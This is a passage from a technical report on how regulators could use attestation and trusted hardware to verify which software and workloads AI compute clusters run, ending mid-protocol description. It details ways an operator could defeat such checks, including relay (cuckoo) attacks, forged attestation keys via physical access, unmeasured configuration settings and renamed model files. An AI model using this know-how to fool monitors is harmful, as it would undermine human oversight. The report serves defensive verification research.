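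A reproducible build still requires the operator to hand over its source. An attested build can avoid this by compiling the program inside a trusted execution environment, whose hardware signs a record of the build's inputs and outputs. *Kettle* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the verifier no longer has to repeat the build but has to trust the hardware.

Imamura adds an attested audit, so that the regulator needn't read the source either. It works in four steps:

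1. A public build program compiles the secret source code and certifies that source with hash s produces a program with measurement m.
2. A public audit program tests the same source and certifies that source with hash s produced result v.
3. The operator's server attests that it is running a program with measurement m.
4. The regulator checks that both certificates contain the same s and the same build settings, and that the server's m matches the one in the build certificate.

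The regulator then knows that result v applies to the running program. How much it has learned depends on the test. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs, shows only that no failure occurred during that session. An operator could also run many audits and disclose only the favorable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party specify which audits it requires. The prototype ran a syntax check and a standard security scanner on Python scripts, which is far from establishing whether a developer's whole codebase could train a forbidden model.

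### Reference values from many makers

A server's software comes from several companies, and the regulator needs reference values for all of it. Some companies, such as NVIDIA, publish theirs. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, since updated), Meta downloads NVIDIA's reference values in advance and accepts only the firmware versions it deploys in its own data centres.

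A regulator could do the same. A match with NVIDIA's value shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA released, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the operator's word for that. It still has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware is sound, unless NVIDIA opens the code to inspectors. No outside maker can supply a value for software the operator writes itself, higher in the stack. Independent reference values are therefore easiest to get for firmware and drivers, which reveal least about what the machine is being used for.

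Each layer also needs its own checking software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of containers, which package an application with the files it needs. A policy lists what a confidential virtual machine may run in them, but Trustee, a widely used open-source verifier, reports only the policy's hash. TrustMee adds a component that reads the policy and lists the permitted containers, commands and debug settings. A regulator would need that list because the hash of a policy has the same limitation as the hash of a program.

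### When the software changes every week

Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week to pick up operating system kernel updates, and old images expire within weeks. If a regulator repeated a 12-engineer-week review for every release, it would need 12 full-time reviewers for this one service. The reviews would also be late, because the original review took almost four weeks and Meta would have released several newer images by then.

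Reviewing only the changes would be much faster, provided the regulator can link each new image to its source. Otherwise, small changes are hard to find, and Hess and colleagues warn that altering a single instruction in one program could add a backdoor.

The regulator must also decide whether an operator may run new software before it is approved. Making the operator wait leaves known security holes open, but letting it go ahead gives a dishonest operator time to run something forbidden. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta set a maximum delay between logging a new image and releasing it to researchers, and that it hire an independent reviewer whenever a security embargo prevents release. That may be good enough for a messaging service, but a review is much less useful to a regulator if it arrives after a forbidden training run has finished.

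### What the measurement leaves out

A regulator could review every line of the measured code and still be wrong about the machine, because unmeasured data can change what the code does. The Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, and some of the most serious involved such data.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two gaps in what the measurement covered. The virtual machine loaded some configuration settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used a setting to make the machine load extra code, and attestation would still have passed. The measurement also omitted the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. False tables could have given an imaginary device access to protected memory. Meta now accepts only a fixed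 list of settings and checks their values, and a new bootloader compares the hardware tables with a hash that the measurement covers.

Other flaws were in the checking process. WhatsApp's app accepted the security patch level that the AMD firmware reported for itself, so a compromised old version could appear up to date. Attestation reports contained no nonce, so an attacker could reuse an old report. The machines running the language models did not check the GPUs' attestation reports. Meta fixed all of these flaws before launch. Of the 28 problems in total, it fixed 16 fully and four partly, and chose to leave eight less serious ones.

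One of the eight would concern a regulator more than it concerned Meta. The hash of a model package covers the contents of its files but not their names. Someone could therefore rename the files, keeping their alphabetical order, and make the machine use a different file as the model without changing the hash. Meta replied to Hess and colleagues that these packages cannot introduce unmeasured code. That is a sensible answer if the aim is to protect messages. But a regulator that has approved one model and not another needs the hash to show which one is in use.

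Trail of Bits attributes the problems to gaps in implementation and deployment, not to a fundamental flaw in trusted execution environments, and the fixes support that view. But Meta wanted its reviewers to find problems and gave them everything they needed to look. An operator who wanted a loophole could leave one setting unmeasured and call it an oversight if inspectors noticed. So a regulator has to work out for itself which inputs the measurement should cover, rather than accept the operator's account.

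### After the machine has started

A server may run for weeks after it boots and keep starting new programs. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can extend the record past boot. It hashes files as the machine opens them, keeps a log and adds each entry to a protected register, much as the boot process does. The regulator can then check the log for unapproved programs.

The log depends on the operating system's kernel, which records it. Gloria Z notes that a kernel compromised after boot could alter programs, libraries or configuration files. She also warns that a program's presence does not guarantee that it will run. A safety filter could be in the measured image without ever processing a user's request.

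GPU attestation is further behind. The main processor decides which programs to launch on the GPU and with what settings, and both choices affect the result. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, explain in *WarpGuard* that existing GPU attestation checks code only when it loads. The software that launches GPU programs does not verify that it is launching the intended one. An attacker could swap one genuine, unmodified program for another, and checking the program's hash would not reveal the switch.

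WarpGuard records each launch and follows the program's path as it runs. The prototype works on a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices. It assumes that the operating system, the GPU driver and the recording software are trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a robot maker worried about hackers, but in an AI cluster the operator controls all three.

### Two servers with the same hash

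Suppose two identical servers hold the same language model, but one answers users' questions while the other trains the model further. Both boot the same firmware, operating system kernel and GPU driver, so their registers end with the same value. Their GPUs also report the same firmware measurements. The regulator receives two genuine, up-to-date reports that match every reference value, and it cannot tell which server is training. To distinguish them, it would have to measure something higher in the software stack.

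| What the regulator measures | Would it separate A from B? | Who could supply the reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and GPU driver | No | The makers |
| Operating system | No | Its publisher, or the operator if it builds its own |
| Application container | Only if the operator packages training and inference separately | The operator |
| Launch command and configuration | Often, if the regulator knows how the program interprets them | The operator |
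| Model weights during the job | Yes, if it can see that they change | Nobody, for weights that do not exist yet |
| Programs launched on the GPU | Probably, because training has to update the weights | Nobody at present |

Measuring the container may not show whether a job is training or inference, because common AI libraries support both. An operator could put the code for both in one container and choose between them with a word in the launch command. The regulator would then have to measure the command too, and even that would not be enough if the program accepts new instructions over the network after it starts. Some jobs also combine the two. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, which is inference, and the developer then uses scores for those answers to update the model's weights, which is training.

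NVIDIA can sign the correct hash of a driver, but "training" has no equivalent reference value, so someone has to define the term first. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) counts a five-second recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimiser step, a full update of the model's weights. The definition comes from Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Using only the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU, they separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

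That definition suits an experiment, but a law or treaty would also have to settle, for example, whether a brief adjustment to an approved model counts as training and how large an adjustment may be. Negotiators would have to write those rules, because neither the chip maker nor the operator has the authority. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposed regulations implicitly depend on identifying training reliably. Ansari expects the boundary between training and inference to become less useful as models gain more from computation during inference and as fine-tuning grows more powerful.

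A regulator could avoid part of the problem by approving software instead of trying to recognise training. It would publish a short list of inference programs that cannot update weights or load other code, and require server A to run one of them. A matching measurement would then show that server A is running a program the regulator has examined. This could work well for clusters that only serve finished models. It would not help with server B, where the operator is allowed to train and the regulator wants to know what is being trained.

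### What public logs can and cannot do for training

Companies that run private AI services, such as Apple, WhatsApp and Google, already let outsiders do some of the checking. Gloria Z explains that they publish transparency logs or give outsiders ways to audit the software to make attestation meaningful to users. A transparency log is a public list where a company can add entries but not remove them.

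For WhatsApp, the internet company Cloudflare maintains the log. A user's phone will not connect to a virtual machine whose measurement is not in the log, so Meta cannot secretly build a special version to spy on one person. Meta releases the logged programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps model weights and system prompts private and logs only their hashes.

In 2025, outsiders could not fully reproduce the virtual machine images from source, and in 2026 Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge. The design also relies on Cloudflare to keep the log honestly, which rival states might find hard to accept in a treaty.

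This approach could tell a regulator a lot about inference. Imamura sketches an open-source inference server that loads secret model weights, hashes them and includes the hash in its attestation. The regulator can read the server's code and compare the hash with its list of approved models. A separate certificate can record the model's score on a test. The operator never has to reveal the weights, but the regulator learns nothing about work outside the server's virtual machine.

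Frontier training is a much worse fit. WhatsApp's log is effective because millions of phones won't send their users' messages to any machine that isn't in it. A developer training its own model supplies the code and data itself, so no customer can refuse to send data. Its training code changes often and may contain methods worth hiding from competitors, so publishing it is far less attractive than publishing the code for a service that summarises messages. The run also produces new weights, whose hash nobody could have approved in advance.

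A developer could still log hashes of its training code and the model at regular stages. Inspectors would then have a fixed record to compare with whatever the developer later agreed to show them.

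## Verification when the operator withholds raw measurements

When Google attests its own servers, its verifier has access to every measurement because the measurements already belong to Google. If an AI developer gave a regulator the same measurements, it would be handing over a detailed description of its data centre. Many operators would refuse, including some that had broken no rules.

### What the evidence would reveal

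Firmware versions are probably the most dangerous item to disclose. An attestation report shows which firmware and drivers a machine is running, so anyone who reads it can look up their known vulnerabilities. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, warned in 2004 that exact configuration data makes a machine easier to attack, because the attacker no longer has to analyse the machine. A foreign intelligence agency with reports from a whole fleet could see which servers still lacked last month's patch.

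The reports also contain identifiers. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify a signed statement that links an Intel machine's identifier to its owner. They caution that the identifier can be used to track a machine across attestations, and that anyone who receives the statement learns who owns it. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, which protects privacy but would also make it look like a different machine to a regulator.

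With enough identifiers, an outsider can count the fleet and see how fast it grows. Certificates can also reveal locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on proving that a confidential virtual machine runs in a genuine cloud data centre, notes that virtual TPM certificates often encode the cloud region and availability zone.

Regular reports would reveal more than a single report. If 4,000 servers load the same new container on one night, an outsider can guess that a large job has started. If half the servers report no jobs for a week, the outsider learns something about the operator's spare capacity. A hash of proprietary software conceals the code but shows which sites run the same program and how often it changes. Container lists and launch commands could name customers or unreleased models.

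### Good reasons and convenient ones

An operator may have sound reasons to withhold raw measurements. It may have promised its customers confidentiality, and its launch commands may contain training settings that a competitor would like to copy. A government may object to any foreign access to a cluster that does military work.

Some settings are also secret because people who knew them could get around them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) discusses a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. Applicants who knew the model and the scoring rules in detail could tailor their applications to the model instead of proposing better science. An AI developer could give a similar reason for keeping secret the filters that stop users from obtaining dangerous instructions.

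A cheating operator can give the same reasons for withholding raw measurements as an honest one. A launch command might contain a valuable training setting, or it might show that a cluster declared for inference is training a model. The regulator would have to read the command to know which, and the operator is refusing to show it.

An operator's refusal to hand over raw measurements is weak evidence of cheating when honest operators also have reasons to refuse. Suppose that 5% of operators are cheating and all of them refuse, but 80% of honest operators refuse as well. A refusal then raises the probability that an operator is cheating only from 5% to about 6%. If the regulator instead offers a method that reveals very little, and only 5% of honest operators still refuse while every cheat does, a refusal raises the probability to 51%. Methods that disclose less are valuable partly because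 they give honest operators less reason to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

A regulator can also ask how long the information needs to stay secret. An unpatched firmware version is sensitive until the operator installs the patch, so the operator could agree to disclose the version three months later. If it also refuses delayed disclosure, it needs to give a different reason for withholding the version.

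### A verdict from somebody else's verifier

The simplest way to disclose less is to send the regulator an attestation result instead of the evidence. The regulator might receive a signed daily message stating that 9,940 of 10,000 servers passed. It would learn the size of the fleet and the failure rate, but not the firmware versions.

If the operator runs the verifier and withholds the raw measurements, its signed result gives a regulator almost no check, because the operator could sign the same message whatever its servers were running.

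A chip maker's verifier is a more serious option. NVIDIA already receives evidence from GPUs enrolled in its Fleet Intelligence service and returns a pass or a fail, and it could send a copy of the result to a regulator. The operator would have to let NVIDIA see the evidence, which many operators already do. The regulator would have to trust NVIDIA to report honestly, as well as trusting its certifying keys. It would also need to know what counts as a pass, since the verifier's policy could be strict or lax.

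TikTok has built a prototype that reduces the need to trust whoever runs the verifier. The verifier provides a cryptographic proof that it carried out the check correctly. The rules of the check are fixed in advance, and a consortium can audit them. The relying party receives a key for testing the proofs, so it can confirm, without repeating the check, that the verifier followed the rules.

*Proof of Cloud* suggests moving the check into the confidential virtual machine that is being checked. The machine already holds the hardware's attestation report and the certificates that reveal its location, so it could compare them and release a single bit, pass or fail. The regulator would have to trust the program that makes the comparison, so it would need that program's measurement and source code.

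### Attesting a property

Sadeghi and Stüble's answer to the confidentiality problem was property-based attestation, in which a machine proves that its software has some required property without identifying the software. For a regulator, the property might be "this inference server cannot update a model's weights". In one version of their scheme, the check works as follows:

1. A trusted third party examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S has property P.
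2. The regulator asks the machine to prove P and sends a nonce.
3. The machine's TPM confirms that the certificate comes from a party the regulator accepts, that it covers P, and that S is the configuration the machine booted.
4. The TPM signs P together with the nonce and returns the result, without revealing S.

Existing TPMs cannot perform the third step, so Sadeghi and Stüble also describe versions in which a small trusted program does the checking or the operator's software proves cryptographically that a valid certificate exists. In a PhD thesis, Debes develops a TPM-based protocol with a similar aim, assuring a verifier that a machine's configuration is intact without revealing anything about the platform.

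The regulator has to trust the third party's examination, which could be as demanding as the code reviews Meta commissioned for WhatsApp. Imamura points out that the credential proves only that the third party signed, not that it inspected anything. A national agency could appoint and supervise a laboratory, but two rival states would have to agree on one that both would allow to read their most valuable code.

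The certificates also go out of date. If someone finds a bug that breaks the certified property, the third party has to revoke every certificate for the affected configurations, and the regulator has to be able to tell when a certificate has been revoked. Sadeghi and Stüble consider short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying solution.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals a little about the configuration, so a regulator that could choose a new property each time could combine the answers to learn specific details. It might ask whether the firmware is newer than version 100, then whether it is newer than version 150. Eight such questions are enough to identify one version among 200. The operator and regulator would therefore have to agree on the list of properties beforehand. The operator would also want the third party to keep its list of certified configurations secret. If the regulator could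 see that only two configurations on the list have the property, a pass would narrow the possibilities to those two.

### Letting a trusted program do the testing

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposes running the application inside a trusted virtual machine to avoid relying on a certificate issued long before the program runs. The virtual machine here is a language runtime, like the one that executes Java programs, not a confidential virtual machine. The runtime controls everything the application does, so it can inspect the application's code, monitor its inputs and report its state during the run.

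The remote party can send its own test program for the runtime to apply. A regulator might use one to test whether an inference server can open arbitrary network connections, because a server with that ability may accept new instructions after passing attestation. The regulator would receive the answer and a hash of the runtime. It would have to trust the runtime's code, but it could review that code once and then use the runtime to check many applications.

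Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing program. Their method depends on portable code such as Java bytecode, which preserves much of a program's structure. They say this high-level attestation does not work on native code, the instructions a processor executes directly. Much of the demanding work in an AI cluster runs as native code on GPUs, so the method would fit the software that manages jobs better than the jobs themselves.

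The operator would also have to worry about the regulator's tests, because a hostile test program could extract secrets through its answers. Haldar and colleagues let the machine's owner limit what a test may do, but an operator with that power can also block tests whose results it doesn't want to disclose.

### A neutral verifier inside a trusted execution environment

Another approach is to run the ordinary check of raw measurements where the regulator cannot see them. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, describes the general method. The two sides agree on a program that tests whether private data has a certain property. The program runs inside a TEE and requests an attestation report only if the test succeeds, so the report serves as proof that the data has the property.

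For a fleet, the operator would feed its servers' signed measurements into the TEE, and the agreed program would compare them with the attestation policy. The regulator would receive a verdict signed by the TEE's hardware, along with a measurement of the program. If the program is public and anyone can rebuild it, the regulator can confirm that the agreed program produced the verdict. The regulator would learn the verdict and anything else the program was written to disclose.

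Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent trusted execution environments below 10%. Attestation reports are also small and quick to verify. An AMD report is about 640 bytes and takes a laptop 13 milliseconds to verify, while an Intel report is 2,355 bytes and takes 27 milliseconds.

The regulator now relies on attestation twice, for the servers and for the machine that checks them. A chip maker willing to misuse its key could forge the verdict without forging any server's report. Using a different maker's chip for the verifier would help only with the verifier's attestation. An undetected hardware fault could also produce a false proof, whereas the same fault while generating a purely mathematical proof would make that proof fail.

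Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host such a verifier, because an operator could tamper with the hardware to forge results and a hostile host could try to steal the private data. Imamura suggests a cloud company, which could work for a national regulator checking a small developer. But the largest cloud companies run AI clusters of their own, and rival states may not regard any of them as neutral.

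### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data that makes it true. Its soundness comes from mathematics, so it does not need a trusted machine to do the checking. For attestation, the operator would prove a statement like this one:

"I have an attestation report that contains your nonce. Its signature chains to the chip maker's root certificate, and its measurements are on the approved list."

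The regulator would receive the proof and nothing else from the report, so it would not learn which entry on the list matched or which chip signed. *Proof of Cloud* sketches how to handle such a list with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one so that a short calculation can show that an item belongs to the set. Its example is a list of root certificates from approved cloud providers. According to the paper, the main difficulty is likely to be persuading the providers to publish the information that the proof needs.

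Proofs of this kind already exist for Intel's reports. According to Automata Network, which makes software for checking them on blockchains, a proof takes two to five minutes to produce and can be verified instantly. Proving 10,000 reports would therefore take one prover 333 to 833 hours. Proving a whole fleet of that size every day would require 14 to 35 provers working in parallel, which would cost little compared with an AI cluster. Proving a random sample of 300 servers would take one prover 10 to 25 hours.

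Proving a computation itself takes much more computation than proving facts about a signed report. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites zkLLM, a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's processing of 2,048 tokens. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. But proof systems are quickly getting faster. By August, a start-up called Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single NVIDIA H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Its system handles at most 16,000 tokens at a time and rounds its matrix multiplications to integers.

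If proofs of inference become routine, a regulator could check which model produced an output without relying on attestation. For now, an operator can save effort by postponing the proofs. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) applies this idea to bills for language model services. The provider commits to its records while serving the customer and produces proofs only if audited. For a request involving eight calls to the model, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. Auditing a tenth of the calls in a batch of 100 requests took two processors about six seconds.

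A zero-knowledge proof can be valid even when the underlying report is false, as it will be if the operator forged the report with a stolen key. The regulator also has to trust whoever translated the statement into mathematics, and some efficient proof systems require several parties to carry out a trustworthy setup beforehand.

Hiding the chips' identities creates a further problem, because 10,000 valid proofs could all come from one well-behaved server. The proof could include a tag that prevents this:

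tag = H(device identifier, nonce)

If every server answers the same nonce, two proofs from one server have the same tag and the regulator can reject the duplicate. The next round uses a new nonce, so the tags change and the regulator cannot follow a server over time. However, anyone with a list of device identifiers could calculate the tags, and the chip maker may have such a list.

These proofs suit a treaty partly because any member state can check them. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh note in *From Interaction to Independence* that ordinary attestation often limits checking to trusted parties with access to confidential device data, and they use zero-knowledge proofs to open it to the public. Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues (2026) develop a privacy-preserving scheme for groups of devices in *PIRANHAS*. If all members can verify the same proof, the accused state cannot complain that only its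 rival saw the evidence.

### Commitments and random challenges

An operator can also commit to its measurements now and reveal a few of them later. If it does this by sending the regulator only a hash of each server's configuration, the regulator can work out the configuration without reversing the hash, by hashing every possible configuration until one matches. With 200 possible firmware versions, 50 driver versions and 1,000 operating system kernels, there would be 10 million combinations, and a computer that calculates a million hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds.

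The operator can prevent this by adding a random number r to the measurement m before hashing:

c = H(m, r)

Here c is the commitment. If r is 256 bits long, the regulator would have to guess both m and r, and r has 2^256 possible values. The operator cannot later substitute a different measurement, because it has no practical way to find another m and r that give the same c. To open the commitment, the operator reveals m and r, and the regulator recalculates the hash.

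Each server needs its own r. If the operator used the same r for every server, servers with identical software would have identical commitments, and opening one would let the regulator test guesses about all the others.

A daily check of 10,000 servers could then run like this:

1. The regulator sends a nonce, and each server's root of trust signs its measurements together with it.
2. The operator sends the regulator 10,000 commitments, one for each signed report.
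3. The regulator chooses 300 of them at random.
4. The operator opens those 300, and the regulator checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements.

The operator has to commit to a report for every server before it learns which servers the regulator will choose. Otherwise it could prepare 300 good reports and ignore the rest. A sample of 300 servers gives a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of them fleet-wide, provided nobody can forge the reports.

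The operator may suspect that the regulator is picking the servers it is most curious about instead of choosing at random. Commitments can solve this too. The operator commits to a secret number, the regulator announces its own number, and the operator then opens its commitment. The sum of the two numbers determines the sample, so neither side can control which servers are chosen.

The commitment guarantees only that the record has not changed since the operator committed to it. The record could have been false from the start, so each one must contain a report signed by the root of trust. The regulator therefore still depends on the chip maker and on the security of the servers, as it would if it received all the raw evidence.

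Sampling also hides less from the regulator than it appears to. If the regulator opens 300 of 10,000 servers each day, it will have seen about 60% of them after a month. It learns about the fleet as a whole even sooner. If 2,000 servers are missing a patch, about 60 of them will be in the first sample, which gives the regulator a good estimate of how much of the fleet is vulnerable.

### Opening the records in a controlled room

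The operator can limit these leaks by opening the records only inside a controlled room. The working draft on low-trust verification proposes a room within the operator's own facility, cut off from outside networks. The records would come mainly from taps on network cables, but attestation reports could be examined there too.

The regulator sends the hashes it wants to challenge through a one-way link into the room, and the operator supplies the matching records. At least three computers then examine the records separately, including one trusted by the operator, one by the regulator and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, the result may be only the list of challenged hashes.

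The regulator has to trust its own computer and the physical arrangements that connect it to the records. It doesn't have to trust the operator's computer, because a false pass would require all three to agree. The room can also run software too complicated to turn easily into a zero-knowledge proof. Because the operator keeps the records, inspectors can re-examine old ones when better software becomes available.

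The operator mainly fears that the regulator's computer will leak secrets. The computer cannot send messages directly, but it can be made to give a wrong answer, so that the comparison fails and no result appears. The presence or absence of a result can then encode a 1 or a 0. At one bit per deliberate fault, 256 faults could leak a 256-bit encryption key. The draft therefore calls for the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults before an investigation begins.

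The timing of a result could also carry information, so in the draft, equipment controlled by the operator receives each result and sends it on at a random time or in a batch. A copy goes back to the regulator's computer, which can check that the operator hasn't altered the result.

It is still unclear how many rooms there should be. A room in every data centre would keep sensitive records on site, but each additional room is another place where they could leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but operators would have to transport their records there securely.

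### What nuclear inspectors learned

Arms control researchers worked on a very similar problem long before anyone proposed inspecting AI clusters. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal the warhead's design. Researchers proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement in isolation and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

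The draft describes two examples. CIVET analyses detector data with software that the two sides develop together, running on simple hardware that both can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware built only to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum.

The host needs to know that such a device won't reveal the measurement, and the inspector needs to know that its green light is genuine. Arms control specialists call the second requirement authentication. The inspector would like to take the device home after the inspection and dismantle it, but the host is unlikely to allow that because the device has handled secret data.

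Inspectors can instead choose one of several devices at random to use and dismantle the rest. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, one party similarly opens all but one of the program copies. This check fails if the host has tampered with every device in a way that dismantling does not reveal. A review quoted in the draft found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

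The practical lesson was to make the device do as little as possible. Such a device suits the narrowest form of attestation, because checking a signature and looking up a hash are small, fixed tasks. It is less suited to anything that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a program could train a forbidden model. The controlled room needs no such shared device, but if all the computers must agree, the operator can block an unfavourable result by making its own computer disagree. The regulator then has reason to be suspicious but no failed result.

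An AI cluster also changes far more often than a warhead. An information barrier for warheads can run the same check for years, while one for servers needs new reference values whenever the operator updates its software. After each update, both sides must inspect the barrier again or trust whoever installed the new values.

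## Physical access by the party being checked

The proofs, commitments and controlled rooms described above all start from a report signed by a chip. That chip is in a server in the operator's building, where the operator's staff can open the case at any time and the regulator is not present.

### What chip makers leave to the host

Makers of commercial trusted hardware rely on cloud companies to lock their data halls, watch them with cameras and limit what their own technicians may touch. Asad and colleagues describe this arrangement for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. AMD's design treats the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the employees who administer them as hostile, but it assumes that whoever physically hosts the running machine will not attack the hardware. In most clouds, one company both administers the software and hosts the machine, so the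 design depends on physical security provided by the same company whose software it treats as hostile.

A tenant can sensibly accept attestation that doesn't protect against physical attacks. These attacks need someone beside the machine, whereas software can be attacked from anywhere. A cloud company would gain little by spying on its tenants this way and could lose its business. An ordinary tenant also has a contract it can enforce in court.

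Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes users without this protection. Flashbots runs blockchain services on confidential virtual machines, and many of its users compete with one another, hide their identities and have no contract with the server's owner. They need to know whether that owner could tamper with the hardware, but an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage. Flashbots calls this the "physical-access gap".

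A regulator may have legal powers that these users lack, but it faces the same gap. Its problem is also harder, because it knows that the party it is checking physically controls the server, whereas the users only worry that the wrong party might.

### The 2025 findings and the replies

In 2025, academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a current server and less than $1,000 of equipment can obtain attestation keys and forge passing results, including for NVIDIA's GPU attestation (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*).

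Intel and AMD both replied on 28 October 2025 that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and Intel had already held that it does not defend against them. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations. Intel's announcement, named *TEE.fail* (2025) after the research, lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

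Both replies are consistent with what the companies had promised their customers. In effect, the manufacturers have warned that a regulator would be using the chips for a purpose they exclude.

Newer hardware and firmware have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. AMD's current firmware checks the memory configuration for one type of manipulation at startup, and the attestation report shows whether the check finished. AMD's newer chips can also stop the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted contents of a virtual machine's memory. This helps against hostile software, but Chuang and colleagues found that it doesn't stop an attacker with physical access.

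Some Intel chips have an optional mode that attaches a short authentication code to each block of memory, according to a technical paper from Intel (2026). If anyone alters the data outside the processor, the code no longer matches and the processor detects the change. The mode uses space that would otherwise help correct memory errors, so operators who turn it on lose some reliability. It detects only altered memory, and an attacker with physical access to the machine might attempt other attacks.

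A regulator could require operators to turn these protections on, and for some of them the attestation report would show whether the operator had complied. But servers already in use will probably stay in use for years, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) judges that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic.

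### Which machine is answering?

A relay, in which one machine's genuine evidence passes as another's, can mislead a regulator even if nobody has tampered with a chip. Suppose the regulator sends a nonce to server 4,812, which is running forbidden software. It forwards the nonce to a server running only permitted software in the next hall, which signs the nonce along with its own clean measurements. Server 4,812 then returns the answer as its own. The regulator receives a genuine signature, a fresh nonce and measurements that match the expected values.

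Parno first described the problem in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, and called it the cuckoo attack. In Parno's example, malware on a user's computer forwards her questions to a TPM in the attacker's possession. The TPM maker's certificate doesn't help her, because it shows only that the answer came from some genuine TPM.

Parno wrote Alice's reasoning as a set of logical rules. In plain words, three of them are:

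- a chip inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy
- a chip inside a computer that is not physically secure is untrustworthy
- if a computer claims to contain a certain chip, then it does.

Alice's computer is on her desk, so she considers it physically secure. The malware claims that the attacker's chip is inside it. By the first and third rules that chip is trustworthy, but it is really in the attacker's machine, so by the second rule it is untrustworthy. The contradiction comes from the third rule, which takes the computer's own word for which chip it contains. Parno replaces that rule with another:

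TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

If someone Alice trusts vouches that a particular chip is in a particular computer, she may conclude that it is. Parno suggests, for example, that the manufacturer could print a code on the computer's case that identifies the chip inside. Alice could then photograph the code and accept answers only from that chip.

Alice cannot rule out this attack by disconnecting her computer from the network or by timing the answer. Disconnecting the computer stops it from forwarding anything, but an attacker who owns the other TPM could extract its key beforehand and give it to the malware. Timing relies on the fact that a distant chip should take longer to reply, but a TPM needs half a second or more to sign, and light could travel around the earth about four times in that period. TPMs have hardly become more useful for timing since then. *Proof of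 Cloud* measured about 0.55 seconds for a signed report from a hardware TPM.

Timing can work better with other chips. Ansari cites a proposal to estimate an AI chip's location from how quickly it responds to several dozen servers at known locations. This would cost less than $1 million over several years. It could reveal that a chip had left the country, which matters for export controls, but it would not distinguish between two servers in the same building or show who had opened them.

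A regulator that keeps its own list of device keys, as Google does, can detect a relay. If the entry for server 4,812 lists one particular chip, an answer from a neighboring server carries the wrong identity and fails the check. The list has to cover the GPUs as well as the main processor, or a server could answer with a report from a GPU installed elsewhere.

Parno's first two rules still apply, though. A regulator can use a list to identify which chip answered, but the list does not make the computer around that chip physically secure, and the operator can open every server on it.

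### Certifying who runs the machine

The industry's main response to the 2025 findings has been to let a verifier check who runs a machine. If a trustworthy cloud company vouches for a server, the tenant can assume that the server is in a guarded building where outsiders can't reach it. There are at least four ways to check who runs a machine.

AMD's method, which is older than the 2025 findings, is a signing key specific to the cloud company. Normally an AMD processor signs its reports with a key derived from secrets in that individual chip. A cloud company enrolled with AMD can request a different key for one of its machines, and AMD derives that key from a seed it keeps for the company. The certificate then links the report to the company but no longer identifies the chip. Some cloud companies prefer this because they don't want outsiders to recognise individual machines. It is worse for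 a regulator, who could not tell whether ten reports came from ten servers or from one.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements identify the machine. In the procedure Flashbots describes, the owner first records the permanent number of each processor it buys. When a server first boots, it generates a second identifier, and Intel signs a manifest linking that identifier to the processors inside. The owner then signs an endorsement stating that it owns the machine with this identifier. The identifier also appears in the machine's attestation evidence, so a verifier can check it against the endorsement. If the owner sells the server, it resets the machine, which generates a new identifier that the old endorsement doesn't match.

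Data Center Execution Assurance, the protocol in *Proof of Cloud*, uses two roots of trust in the same server. One belongs to the processor maker and reports on the confidential virtual machine. The other is a TPM that the cloud company has certified, and it reports on the host. In the stronger version, for a server that a tenant rents whole, the protocol works like this:

1. As the server boots, the TPM records the host's firmware, its hypervisor and a program that acts as a virtual TPM.
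2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the host is in the approved state.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key's public half into its own report, which the processor signs.
4. The verifier sends nonces to both sides, then checks both signatures, the hash and whether the boot measurements in the two reports agree.

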